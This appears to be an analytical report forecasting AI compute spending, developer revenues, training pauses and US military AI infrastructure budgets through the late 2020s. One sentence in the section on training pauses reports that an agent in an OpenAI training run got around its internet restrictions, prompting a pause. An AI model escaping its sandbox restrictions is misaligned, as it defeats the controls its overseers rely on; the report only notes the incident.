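growth in compute = growth in spending × growth in compute per dollar

Between 2022, when OpenAI trained GPT-4, and 2026, the speed of the largest training systems grew about 3.5-fold a year. Chip performance per dollar improved only about 1.4-fold a year, and the rest of the growth came from bigger budgets. A leading training system cost about $25 billion in 2026. If the cost keeps growing 2.35-fold a year, it will reach about $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030.

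A very rich company could perhaps pay the first of those bills. The second is implausible unless AI has become far more profitable by then. If budgets level off after 2028, compute will grow only as fast as chips improve, or 1.4-fold a year. The largest systems would have become about 2,000 times faster between 2022 and 2028, and the next 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050.

Cheaper chips would soften the slowdown. Nvidia earns a large profit on each chip, and competition could reduce that profit once demand stops exceeding supply. But even if this cut the cost of a system by as much as 60%, developers would get 2.5 times as much compute for their money, a one-time gain equal to less than three years of growth at 1.4-fold a year.

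A calculation based on factory output gives a somewhat faster rate. If production of AI chips grows 30% a year and performance per chip grows 20%, compute grows 1.56-fold a year, and the second 2,000-fold increase arrives around 2045. But chip companies pay for research out of their sales, so if sales level off, chips may improve more slowly than 1.4-fold a year, which would deepen the slowdown.

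2028 now looks early for spending to level off. Amazon alone plans to spend roughly $220 billion in 2026, so the largest companies could afford a $140 billion system built over two years. The 2030 bill of $770 billion would be harder to afford, because it is slightly more than Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together plan to spend in 2026. On this reasoning, spending is more likely to level off around 2030, and only if AI is not bringing in much more revenue by then.

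### Paying for the next tenfold increase

The cost of ten times as much compute depends on how soon buyers want it. The four companies' capital expenditure of about $750 billion is a convenient starting point, although some of it has nothing to do with AI. If compute per dollar keeps improving 1.4-fold a year, buying ten times as much compute each year would cost:

| Time taken to reach ten times the compute | Yearly spending at the end |
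|---|---|
| 2 years | $3.8 trillion |
| 4 years | $2.0 trillion |
| 7 years | $0.7 trillion |

The industry could therefore get its tenfold increase without a larger budget if it waited until after 2030. Getting it by 2030 would take nearly three times as much money a year, and rising memory prices could raise that amount.

Anthropic's prospectus is the best public evidence on whether AI can earn that much. The company had revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, compared with $2.6 billion a year earlier. It spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half, or 55% of its revenue, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). In the second quarter it made its first operating profit, of close to $1 billion. (Companies do not normally have such part-year figures audited.)

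Headlines about the filing focused more on a net loss of $80.7 billion for the half-year. Of that loss, $72.4 billion was an accounting charge, recorded because notes that investors can exchange for shares became more valuable as Anthropic's value rose. The charge has almost no effect on the company's ability to pay for chips.

Figures for OpenAI are weaker because they come from unnamed sources. One source on its funding talks told Reuters that annualised revenue was $50 billion and was projected to reach $70 billion by the end of 2026, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). Axios had already reported nearly $70 billion in late September. At the lower figure, OpenAI's revenue would roughly cover the $50 billion it committed to spend on compute in 2026, with nothing left for its other costs.

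There is a good case that investment will continue. Anthropic's second-quarter revenue was almost 15 times that of a year earlier, while its compute and infrastructure costs were only four times as high. Epoch AI wrote in 2024 that new models earning over $20 billion in their first year would help convince investors, and Anthropic passed that amount in nine months. Anthropic can also pay its near-term bills. About $70.7 billion of its commitments fall due in the year to September 2027, and it raised about $105 billion from its stock-market listing and a private share sale. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that it already had $131 billion on hand.

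The later commitments are harder to cover. If the remaining $830 billion falls due evenly over five years, Anthropic will owe about $166 billion a year. To keep compute at 60% of revenue, it would need to earn about $277 billion a year, four times its rate in the third quarter of 2026. If the payments were spread over ten years, it would need only twice its third-quarter rate. Revenue grew very fast in the third quarter, by nearly half, but more slowly than in the second, when it more than doubled.

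The owners of data centres face a similar gap. If the equipment and buildings they pay for in 2026 last five years on average, they have to earn back about $150 billion a year to cover that one year's spending. Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the biggest users, together pay about $90 billion a year for compute, which is not enough to justify the investment at present. The owners also earn revenue from other customers, advertising and their own products, so the investment could still be profitable.

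Some of the money also circulates among the same companies. AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, which all make chips or sell computing power, supplied the $26 billion in Anthropic's private share sale. Amazon and Google supply much of Anthropic's compute and own 28.4% of the company. Suppliers can sensibly invest in a growing customer, but chip orders that depend on suppliers' money are weaker evidence of demand than orders funded by revenue from users.

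Investors became more cautious in late 2026, though they still bought a record amount of stock. Prospective buyers cut their valuation of Anthropic from as much as $2 trillion in early October to between $1.1 trillion and $1.3 trillion after a sharp fall in technology shares. Meta was trying to raise up to $95 billion by selling shares, and SpaceX arranged a $40 billion deal to lease chips and servers, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026).

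AI revenue can probably support the spending already due in 2027. A tenfold increase in compute by 2030 would require trillions of dollars a year in AI revenue, which would be possible only if AI took over a noticeable share of the world's paid work.

### Pauses in training

Developers can also slow down by choice. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic said it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool-using inference for its most capable models after an agent in a training run got around its internet restrictions.

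A short pause has little direct effect on the demand for chips. If final training runs take a twentieth of OpenAI's compute, as the earlier estimates suggest, stopping all of them for two weeks frees about 0.2% of a year's compute. The company still has to pay for the machines, and in a shortage it can use them to serve customers, run experiments on smaller models or test the safety of the paused models. The September pause was broader because it included agents, which use far more tokens than people who chat, but it applied only to the most capable models.

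Suppliers reported no drop in demand afterwards. TSMC raised its forecast of 2026 sales growth to 44% in October, and Nvidia increased its commitments to its own suppliers. Neither fact is strong evidence that demand held up, because customers order chips many months ahead.

A long pause would matter more because customers pay for better models. A year without them would probably slow revenue growth and make the next round of data centres harder to finance. Zavier Wong, an analyst at the trading company eToro, said that chipmakers would quickly be affected if AI laboratories slowed development or spent less because of funding costs, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026). Demand would fall less if existing models still had a lot of unused value. If many companies were still learning to use them, inference could absorb most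 of the spare chips for a year or two.

At Anthropic's listing, chief executive Dario Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that the company's systems are safe (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will not slow frontier AI development on its own. If only one developer stops, its customers can move to rivals, and their demand for chips moves with them. Only an industry-wide pause would be likely to reduce total demand for chips.

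Local opposition to data centres could restrict computing more directly than any pause in training, because a data centre that never gets a permit can neither train models nor serve users. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) describes the Democrats who won the US midterm elections in November 2026 as sceptical of data centres. It is too early to tell whether they will pass laws that limit construction.

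### Two paths for the 2030s

In the first path, AI raises economic output enough to pay for its own growth. Suppose spending on AI infrastructure reaches $2 trillion a year in 2030 and then grows 30% a year, while compute per dollar improves 1.4-fold a year. The compute bought each year would be about 400 times larger in 2040 than in 2030. Spending in 2040 would be nearly $28 trillion, a little under a quarter of world output in 2025. Such spending is possible only if by then AI has made the world economy much larger or replaced much other investment and paid work.

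In the second path, AI remains useful but does not transform the economy. Spending grows with world output, at perhaps 3% a year, and the compute bought each year rises about 40-fold over the decade, or about 85-fold at the factory-based rate of 1.56-fold a year. Chipmakers would still sell more computing power every year, though growth would seem slow compared with the 2020s. Growth would probably be uneven, because companies that had borrowed to prepare for the first path would have to cut back sharply before spending recovered.

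An observer could tell the paths apart by watching the following:

| | AI pays for its own growth | Growth follows chips and the economy |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' revenue | keeps pace with their compute bills | falls behind commitments as they come due |
| Source of money | mostly profits | mostly debt, new shares and suppliers |
| Chip rental prices | hold up while capacity grows | fall while chips stand idle |
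| Chip and memory makers | start factories that will open in the mid-2030s | delay factories they have already announced |
| Customers' output per worker | grows faster across many industries | grows faster mainly in software |
| Length of training runs | stays short because better chips arrive quickly | increases because waiting for better chips gains less |

Some of these signs are ambiguous on their own. Rental prices would also fall if factories caught up with demand that was still growing, and a profitable company may borrow because debt is cheap. Buyers paying penalties to leave their compute contracts would be a much clearer sign of the second path.

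## What defence ministries have requested and what has been funded

Defence ministries could keep buying computing power even if AI earned too little to attract more private investment. In the largest published plan, the US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) asked Congress in April 2026 for $46.0 billion for AI infrastructure. By early December, Congress had provided none of it.

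### What armed forces need computing for

Armed forces use AI to search intelligence reports, find vehicles in satellite images, schedule repairs, write software and steer drones. Much of the data is secret, so the models that handle it run on computers cut off from the public internet. A commercial cloud company can rent idle chips to another customer, but a ministry with its own secret data centre usually cannot. Military chips will therefore probably sit idle more often, so a ministry will need more of them for the same work.

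The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) describes three kinds of computing site. A "strategic training core" would train models. Regional centres inside and outside the continental United States would be located beside the Combatant Commands, the headquarters that direct US operations. Computers in shipping containers would go to forces in the field.

Adapting an existing model to classified data takes much less compute than training a new one. Suppose the Pentagon takes a model with 100 billion active parameters and trains it further on 100 billion tokens of classified text. This would take 6 × 10²² FLOP by the rule C = 6ND, or under three days on 1,000 H100s at 25% utilisation. Training a new model with 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 1,700 times as much compute. The department has not said publicly whether the training core is for adapting existing models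 or training new ones, which greatly affects how large it needs to be.

Inference could need far more computing power than adaptation. The department has about 3 million people, counting reservists and civilians. If each used as many tokens as the average Meta employee, together they would use 2.1 quadrillion a month, about two-thirds of what Google processed across all its products in May 2026. On the earlier assumptions of 100 billion active parameters and 25% utilisation, that would occupy about 320,000 H100s. Few soldiers work like software engineers, so a tenth of that, about 32,000, is more plausible. Regional centres would handle much of this work close to the commands, because the commands might lose their long-distance connections in a war.

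Computers in drones are much smaller than those in data centres. A drone running a model with 1 billion parameters on 10 camera frames a second, at 256 tokens per frame, would need about 5 trillion operations a second. At 25% utilisation, a chip with about 1% of an H100's peak 8-bit speed is enough. A fleet of 100,000 such drones would carry about as much computing power as 1,000 H100s, and drone makers would use small, low-power chips rather than data-centre chips. A ministry can therefore spend heavily on drones without buying much AI computing power.

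### The American request

The US fiscal year 2027 runs from October 2026 to September 2027. The Department of War's *Overview* (2026) gives its total request as $1,450 billion, an increase of 44% on 2026:

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discretionary funding | $848 billion | $858 billion | $1,100 billion |
| Mandatory funding | $2 billion | $152 billion | $350 billion |
| Supplemental funding | $12 billion | | |
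| Total | $862 billion | $1,009 billion | $1,450 billion |

Congress approves discretionary funding each year in appropriations bills. In this request, mandatory funding means one-off money that Congress would provide through reconciliation, the procedure that lets the Senate pass some fiscal bills by a simple majority. The White House's figure of $1.5 trillion is larger because it also covers national defence spending outside the department, such as nuclear weapons work at the Department of Energy.

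All $46.0 billion for "Sovereign AI Infrastructure" is in the mandatory request, of which it makes up 13%. It's almost as much as the $47.0 billion that the department wants from the same source for munitions. The line items at the end of the mandatory request divide it into three parts:

| Budget line | Type of money | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Major equipment, Office of the Secretary | procurement | $29.5 billion |
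| Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) | operation and maintenance | $12.3 billion |
| Sovereign AI Infrastructure, DISA | procurement | $4.2 billion |

DISA runs the department's shared networks and computing services. Operation and maintenance money normally pays for running costs such as staff, electricity, repairs and rented services, so at most $33.7 billion, or 73% of the total, is for buying equipment.

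The department does not break down how much of that would go to chips, servers, networks and buildings. The $29.5 billion is in a general equipment line that also holds $1 billion for an investment fund. The department plans to expand its regional centres, which will need space, power and cooling as well as chips, but the only military construction money in the mandatory request is $407 million for a radar and small homeland defence projects. Either the equipment lines cover data-centre buildings, or the department expects to use existing buildings, contractor-owned sites or money from another budget. If chips took half of the equipment money, the share that EPRI assumes for AI data centres, that would be about $17 billion.

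The department uses the term "sovereign AI Arsenal" for both the $29.5 billion line and the whole $46.0 billion. It describes the $46.0 billion as a multi-year investment, so dividing that sum by the price of a chip would not give the number of chips bought in one year.

The government would not necessarily own everything described as "sovereign". MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* describes the money as being for government-owned infrastructure, but the Department of War also plans "strategic investment" in sites that contractors own and operate. Some of the money could therefore reach cloud companies that are already building data centres for private customers.

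The department justifies the request by saying that its offices now buy chips as they need them, in "fragmented, disconnected" clusters. It argues that one shared system would remove duplication and give the government more bargaining power with suppliers. This is a sensible reason to buy centrally, but some of the $46.0 billion would replace purchases the offices would have made anyway. The department does not publish how many chips the offices already have or how much they spend on them.

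### AI money outside the main line

The department puts its total request for AI and for Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control at $58.5 billion. The second of these is a programme to connect sensors, commanders and weapons across the armed services. Besides the $46.0 billion, the total includes:

- $6.8 billion to put AI into military platforms and office systems
- $2.3 billion for the Joint Fires Network and the Maven Smart System, software that combines intelligence data and helps commanders choose targets
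- $2.2 billion for AI research and development

With the infrastructure money, these items add up to $57.3 billion of the $58.5 billion total. The department does not itemise the other $1.2 billion. It also does not separate the cost of computing from the cost of software and engineers, so a forecaster who treats the whole total as spending on chips will badly overestimate military demand.

The mandatory request also contains $2.4 billion for "AI-Enabled Deterrence", whose details are classified, and $500 million for projects meant to speed up the use of AI in cyber operations, intelligence reports, manufacturing and maintenance. The $58.5 billion may already include these sums.

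Drones get more money than AI infrastructure. The department wants $53.6 billion for a programme called Drone Dominance, again all mandatory. It divides the money as follows:

| Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|
| Buying unmanned aircraft, vessels and vehicles | $16.9 billion |
| Defence against enemy drones | $14.4 billion |
| Supplying drone forces under attack | $13.5 billion |
| Software and controls that let drones work together | $4.5 billion |
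| Training, staff and exercises | $4.3 billion |

None of these budget lines shows spending on computers. The software line would pay for some development and testing on data-centre chips, but that spending could not exceed the line's full $4.5 billion.

Some of the request would increase the supply of chips instead of the demand for them. The request includes $23.6 billion for loans, purchase commitments and other support under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government finance important domestic industries. Microelectronics could receive some of this money, as could industries such as missiles, castings and batteries. The department specifically mentions secure advanced packaging, but mostly for chips in weapons, so the money may do nothing to relieve the shortage of packaging for AI chips.

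### From June to the midterm elections

Putting the AI money in a reconciliation bill meant that it could pass with Republican votes alone. Annual spending bills usually need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, so some Democrats have to agree. A reconciliation bill passed with only Republican votes in 2025 and provided about $150 billion for defence.

Republicans who write the annual spending bills disliked the plan. In June, *'A terrible risk'* (Novelly, 2026) reported that Senate appropriators had made a second defence reconciliation bill less likely. The same month, the House Appropriations Committee approved a $1.1 trillion defence bill by 34 votes to 27 and left the $350 billion to reconciliation, according to MeriTalk. In its report on the bill, the committee called the administration's strategy "risky and uncoordinated".

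The House committee also added language requiring scrutiny of data centres proposed for military bases (Picon, 2026, *Appropriators weigh in on data centers, minerals loan*). These data centres do not necessarily serve the military. The Air Force, for example, has offered land on its bases to private developers.

The appropriators' main argument was that weapons makers will not expand their factories for one-time funding. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* gives the example of the administration's request for $43.4 billion in one-time funding to start multiyear munitions contracts. The committee called this "at best, a contradiction in terms".

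According to MeriTalk, the Pentagon replied that reconciliation gives it more flexibility to make large one-time investments in new technology. That argument is stronger for AI infrastructure than for missiles, because a data centre is largely a one-time investment. But a data centre also needs electricity and staff every year, and its chips become outdated within several years. The request includes $12.3 billion for operations, but the department does not publish how many years this would cover. Once that money ran out, annual budgets would have to cover these costs, whether or not Congress still supported the project.

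In July the House passed, by two votes, a budget resolution for a much smaller package of $95 billion, including $60 billion for defence. A budget resolution sets the limits for a later reconciliation bill but provides no money itself. Both chambers have to adopt a resolution before that bill can go ahead. The Senate did not vote on one before the November elections, according to *Trump pushes $350B military bill, says Democrats will "block and resist"* (Mesa, 2026).

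Even $60 billion would probably have left little for AI, because it was primarily for the war with Iran, according to DeStefano in *Trump Tells Senate GOP to Move $350B Military Bill "IMMEDIATELY"*. If Congress had instead cut every part of the $350 billion request by the same proportion to reach that total, AI infrastructure would have received about $8 billion.

### The Senate bill of November

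Democrats won control of the next Congress, which meets in January 2027. On 12 November President Trump urged Senate Republicans to pass the full $350 billion before then. Senate Republican leader John Thune replied that they would see whether there was "a political appetite to do it" and that the House had to act first. Rainey (2026), in *Trump Renews Call for $350 Billion Defense Package*, called the full request a long shot and reported that some Pentagon officials were working with congressional committees on a smaller budget.

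Four days later the Senate Appropriations Committee released a $1,072.7 billion defence bill that moved nearly $69 billion from the mandatory request into annual discretionary funding. The bill's total is only $25 million below the administration's discretionary request for the same accounts, so the committee had to offset the additions. It did so partly by cutting shipbuilding and research, as Defense Daily's *Senate Appropriators’ $1.07 Trillion Defense Bill Shifts $69 Billion From Reconciliation Request* reports.

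The committee's summary, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, describes where the largest sums went:

| Item in the Senate bill | Amount |
|---|---|
| New multiyear contracts for munitions | $40.6 billion |
| Golden Dome missile defence | $9.4 billion |
| F-35 fighter aircraft | $5.7 billion |
| Additional money for drones | $3.0 billion |
| Additional money for defence against drones | $2.0 billion |

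These add up to $60.7 billion. If all of them count towards the $69 billion, only about $8 billion is left, and other munitions from the mandatory request probably take up part of that. The Senate bill could therefore move at most about a sixth of the $46.0 billion for AI infrastructure into annual funding, and there is no sign that it moves any. The committee says the shift meets the needs of munitions, aircraft and other programmes that buy equipment year after year, and MeriTalk names missile defence, autonomous systems and munitions as priorities that the bill would fund annually. The detailed tables for DISA and the Office of the Secretary would show whether the remainder includes a smaller AI item.

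The bill is also only a committee's proposal. The committee's chair, Susan Collins, had not announced whether or when it would meet to debate the bill, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026).

### The position in early December

Congress had passed no regular spending bill for 2027 when the fiscal year began. A temporary law signed in September funds the government until 11 December, largely at 2026 levels, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026). In early December the two chambers had still not agreed on total spending for defence and other purposes, as Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’* reports.

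Another temporary funding law that continued spending at the 2026 level would give the AI project nothing. DISA's $4.2 billion line had no funding in 2025 or 2026, according to Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military’s own AI infrastructure*. The White House has asked Congress for exceptions in the next temporary law, including munitions, Golden Dome and a new battleship, according to Defense Daily.

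Mike Rogers, the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee, said that a $350 billion reconciliation bill "is not going to happen", according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Says $350 Billion Defense Reconciliation Bill ‘Not Going To Happen’*. He suggested that a version with about $100 billion for defence might pass before the new Congress meets. If every part of the request were cut by the same proportion, about $13 billion would be left for AI infrastructure, though there would be a strong case for giving munitions and the war a larger share.

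On 5 December the White House budget director, Russell Vought, said that "next year we're not considering reconciliation as the path". Defense Daily's *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path* took this as an acknowledgement that the large bill would probably not pass. Vought's words do not strictly rule out a vote in the last weeks of 2026, and he said that the administration could still reach $1.5 trillion by "different vehicles", which he did not identify in the remarks that Defense Daily quotes. From January any such bill will need Democratic votes, so the Pentagon will probably not receive the $46.0 billion in the form or the year it requested.

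Approved money would also take time to reach chipmakers. Almost a year after Congress passed the 2025 reconciliation law, the Pentagon had committed only 50% of the law's defence funds to contracts and other obligations, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee. At that pace, if Congress approved the full $46.0 billion in December 2026, the Pentagon would commit about $23 billion of it by the end of 2027, and some of the equipment would arrive later.

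### Earlier AI budgets and the intelligence agencies

Comparisons with 2026 are difficult because the Pentagon had no equivalent programme that year. Its 2026 request included $13.4 billion for autonomy and autonomous systems, but $9.4 billion of that was for unmanned aircraft. The 2025 reconciliation law included some specific sums for AI, such as $250 million to expand AI work at US Cyber Command, but the 2027 infrastructure request is 184 times that amount.

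The armed forces already buy some computing that does not appear in AI budget lines. Since 2022 the Pentagon has been able to rent cloud services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle under a shared contract worth up to $9 billion over several years. These services include ordinary storage and office software.

Press reports have given the same figure, $9 billion, for chips for US intelligence agencies. This figure is separate from the cloud contract and much harder to check, because the government publishes its total intelligence spending but not the budgets of individual agencies or programmes. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the $9 billion was requested or approved, how many years it covers, or whether it includes servers and buildings.

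It may also overlap with the Pentagon's plan. The annual defence bill funds the intelligence agencies as well as the armed forces, and the Pentagon describes its $46.0 billion as a joint investment with other agencies. Adding the two figures to get $55 billion could count some machines twice.

### Other governments

NATO members agreed in 2025 to raise defence spending to 5% of GDP by 2035, with 3.5% of GDP for armed forces and other core military needs and 1.5% for related purposes such as infrastructure and protecting networks. The agreement has no target for computing. NATO's regular comparison of members' spending divides it into equipment, personnel, infrastructure and other costs, and a military data centre could fall under several of these. Forecasters therefore cannot work out from the rise in total spending how many AI chips European armed forces will buy.

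NATO bought a version of the Maven Smart System for its own headquarters in 2025 but did not publish the price. The price would include software and support as well as any computing, so it would not show spending on computing alone.

In its 2025 defence review, the UK government promised more than £1 billion for a "digital targeting web" that will use AI and other software to connect sensors with weapons. It also promised to spend at least 10% of the military equipment budget on new technologies, including AI, drones and lasers. Neither promise includes a specific amount for chips or data centres.

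The European Union's main defence programmes also lack a separate total for computing. The European Defence Fund has about €7.3 billion for research and development between 2021 and 2027, spread across fields from ships to cyber defence. A newer scheme offers member states up to €150 billion in loans to buy military equipment. The loans can cover AI, but also ammunition, artillery, drones and air defence, which European armies need urgently. The EU's planned "AI gigafactories", which are very large computing centres, would create demand for chips, but they belong to a civilian programme.

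China's published defence budget for 2025 is about 1.78 trillion yuan (roughly $250 billion) and has no line for AI or computing. Many outside analysts think its real military spending is considerably higher. In 2021, researchers at Georgetown University used public procurement contracts to estimate that China's armed forces spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. The estimate predates the current generation of language models and excludes secret purchases. China's military may also use computing centres that local governments or private companies paid for, in which case its demand for chips would not appear in a defence budget.

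## How much defence spending adds to demand for AI chips

Dividing the Pentagon's funding request by the per-chip price of a working system gives the number of chips the money could buy. The most useful current price is for Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 AI chips (GPUs) that reached customers in volume in late 2026. The brokerage Bernstein estimated in June that a rack costs about $9.1 million, or $126,000 per GPU, according to the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The GPU itself accounts for about $55,000 of that, and the rest covers memory, storage, networking, cooling and other parts.

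### From the request to racks and power

A Rubin rack draws 220 kilowatts, and Bernstein assumes that racks use 78% of a site's electricity, so each rack needs about 280 kilowatts of site capacity. Bernstein also puts the rack's 8-bit speed at 3.5 times that of Blackwell, Nvidia's previous generation. If a Blackwell GB200 chip is equivalent to 2.53 H100s, a Rubin GPU is equivalent to about 8.9.

The table applies these figures to the $29.5 billion equipment line, the largest part of the $46.0 billion request:

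| Share spent on racks | Amount | Racks | GPUs | H100-equivalents | Site power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | $29.5 billion | 3,240 | 233,000 | 2.1 million | 910 MW |
| Half | $14.8 billion | 1,620 | 117,000 | 1.0 million | 460 MW |
| A quarter | $7.4 billion | 810 | 58,000 | 0.5 million | 230 MW |
| Congress provides nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After the votes and statements of late 2026, the outcome in the last row is the most likely for this fiscal year. The department would keep buying chips in small clusters, but this request would not add any more.

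The first row is an upper limit, because the money also has to pay for buildings. *Pentagon Seeks Nearly $30B for AI Supercomputing Modernization* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the plan covers highly secure data centres as well as supercomputers and GPUs. Bernstein puts the full cost of a commercial site at about $47 billion per gigawatt, or $185,000 per GPU. At that price, $29.5 billion buys 160,000 GPUs. Secure military sites probably cost more, so half is a reasonable central case. That would give the Pentagon about as much computing power as Epoch AI projected for Colossus 2 in July 2026. The $4.2 billion that DISA wants for equipment could raise each of the first three rows by up to 14%.

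The rack price is uncertain. Mujtaba's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* reports that Foxconn's chairman has quoted the same $9.1 million, but his figures match Bernstein's so closely that they are probably not independent. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%, latest AI systems now cost $7.8 million* reports a lower estimate from Morgan Stanley. At that price, the central case would rise to 136,000 GPUs. Bernstein thinks estimates near $8 million rely on outdated memory prices. It expects the price of the newest high-bandwidth memory to rise from about $17 per gigabyte to $53 by 2027, roughly when the Pentagon would start buying.

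The computing power that a chip count represents also depends on when the chips are bought. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reports that in late 2025 Bernstein put the cost of a GB200 rack at $5.9 million, including its share of the building. At that price, $29.5 billion would have bought 360,000 GPUs, more than twice as many as at the full cost of a Vera Rubin site, but with about a third less total computing power. Racks of the following generation will cost even more. At the price given by Mujtaba (2026) in *NVIDIA's Rubin Ultra Rack Estimated To Cost $21 Million*, the central case buys only about 700 racks.

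The $12.3 billion for operations could add demand not counted in the table. Electricity for the central case would cost about $0.6 billion a year at Bernstein's rather high power price, so the operations money would cover 20 years of it. The department presumably plans to spend the money on other things too, which may include renting computers. At $2 an hour each, the whole sum would rent 700,000 H100s for a year, or 175,000 for four years. The actual number would be far lower, because much of the money will go to staff, software and networks.

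### Against the private market

The Pentagon has not published a schedule for spending the $46.0 billion, but building on this scale would probably take several years. The next table compares that sum with private spending at the late-2026 rate, assuming the department spends it either in one year or evenly over four. Nvidia's latest quarterly data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion comes to about $430 billion a year.

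| Comparison | Spent in one year | Spread over four years |
|---|---|---|
| $46.0 billion against the capital expenditure of Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta | 6.1% | 1.5% |
| $46.0 billion against Nvidia's data-centre revenue | 10.7% | 2.7% |
| $14.8 billion of racks against Nvidia's data-centre revenue | 3.4% | 0.9% |

The last row is the fairest comparison for a chipmaker, but it still overstates Nvidia's share because other companies sell some of the parts in a rack. All the percentages will shrink if private spending keeps growing.

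NVIDIA's *What is the real cost of running AI at scale* (2026), a marketing page, claims that the largest cloud companies install nearly 1,000 of its 72-GPU racks a week. At that pace, they would need less than two weeks to install all the chips in the central case.

Armed forces would have to spend about $43 billion a year on computing hardware to match a tenth of Nvidia's current data-centre revenue. That is 3% of the $1,450 billion that the Department of War requested for 2027, so a determined government could afford it, but no published budget comes close to that amount. The reported $9 billion for chips for US intelligence agencies would buy about 71,000 GPUs if all of it were spent on racks, but some of those GPUs may already be in the Pentagon's plan.

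A one-time purchase adds to demand only once. Epoch AI estimates that owning and running a commercial data centre, including replacing worn-out or outdated servers, costs $8.5 million a year per megawatt of computing equipment. In the central case, that comes to about $3 billion a year. The orders will stop unless Congress adds roughly that much to the annual budget.

### Purchases and added demand

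If the Pentagon buys 117,000 GPUs, world production may rise by less than that. Some of the purchases replace others the military would have made, and the department can stop renting cloud capacity once it owns machines. The cloud company then rents the freed chips to other customers and needs to buy fewer new ones.

The department needs more than one of its own chips to replace each rented chip. For example, if a rented chip works 60% of the time and a chip in a closed military site works 30%, the department needs two, so moving the work adds one chip to total demand for each rented chip replaced.

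The remaining purchases compete with private buyers. Let G be the government's purchase and Q the total output of AI chips, and suppose that G pushes the price up by a small fraction p. If the elasticity of supply is s, factories make sQp more chips. If the elasticity of private demand has size d, private buyers take about dQp fewer. Together these have to provide the chips that the government bought:

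sQp + dQp = G

Solving for p and putting the result into sQp gives:

added output = G × s/(s + d)

Private buyers give up the rest, G × d/(s + d). The approximation holds when the government's share of the market is small, as it is here.

In the short run, s is close to zero because the factories that make advanced chips and memory are already full. Over several years, manufacturers can build more of them. The values of s and d below are illustrative, since a shortage makes it hard to observe how buyers and factories respond to prices. The table also assumes that a third of the central case replaces other military buying:

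| | Short run | Long run |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of supply, s | 0.1 | 2 |
| Size of the elasticity of private demand, d | 0.5 | 1 |
| Share of net purchases that adds to output | 1/6 | 2/3 |
| GPUs the Pentagon buys | 117,000 | 117,000 |
| GPUs that replace other military buying | 39,000 | 39,000 |
| GPUs taken from private buyers | 65,000 | 26,000 |
| Extra GPUs made | 13,000 | 52,000 |

If the department bought everything within a year, prices would rise by about 4% in the short-run case and by less than 1% in the long-run case. Nvidia might instead keep its prices the same and let customers wait longer. Factories would then have no new reason to expand, and nearly every chip the department received would otherwise have gone to another customer, at least until the backlog cleared.

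By the same arithmetic, chipmakers would hardly be hurt during a shortage if Congress refused the extra spending. In the short-run case, private buyers would take 65,000 of the 78,000 additional GPUs that the Pentagon would have bought.

A glut would reverse this. If factories were idle, s might be 5, and if d were still 0.5, about 91% of net purchases would add to output. Defence orders would therefore help chipmakers most in a slump. If the money arrived only in 2029 and private investment had fallen by then, $14.8 billion of racks could matter much more than the market shares above suggest.

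### Priority-rated orders

US government agencies can also put a priority rating on a contract under the Defense Production Act of 1950. A supplier that cannot meet all its delivery dates must then fill the rated order first. According to the Defense Logistics Agency, which buys supplies for the armed forces, there are two ratings. "DO" covers general defence programmes, and "DX" covers the most urgent ones and needs the explicit approval of the Secretary of War.

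A US company has to accept a rated order if it normally sells the product and can meet the delivery date. *DOE O 544.1B* (2026), an internal Department of Energy order on using these powers, makes clear that this applies even when the rated order makes the company late on unrated orders accepted earlier. The rating also passes down the supply chain, so a server maker with a rated contract should place rated orders for its parts. If Nvidia delayed a cloud company's racks to fill a rated order, the Act would protect it from claims for damages.

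Federal agencies routinely use ratings. They placed over 2.5 million from 2018 to 2024, and the Pentagon accounted for 84% of them, according to *Defense Production Act*, a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress. The Pentagon puts a rating on all its procurement contracts, so its past purchases of AI servers probably carried one, and a contract under the 2027 request would too.

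There is no publicly known case of a rating pushing a private buyer of AI chips down the queue, but such a case would be hard to establish. GAO counts ratings by agency, not by product, and officials told it that agencies cannot see whether a supplier had to rearrange its other orders.

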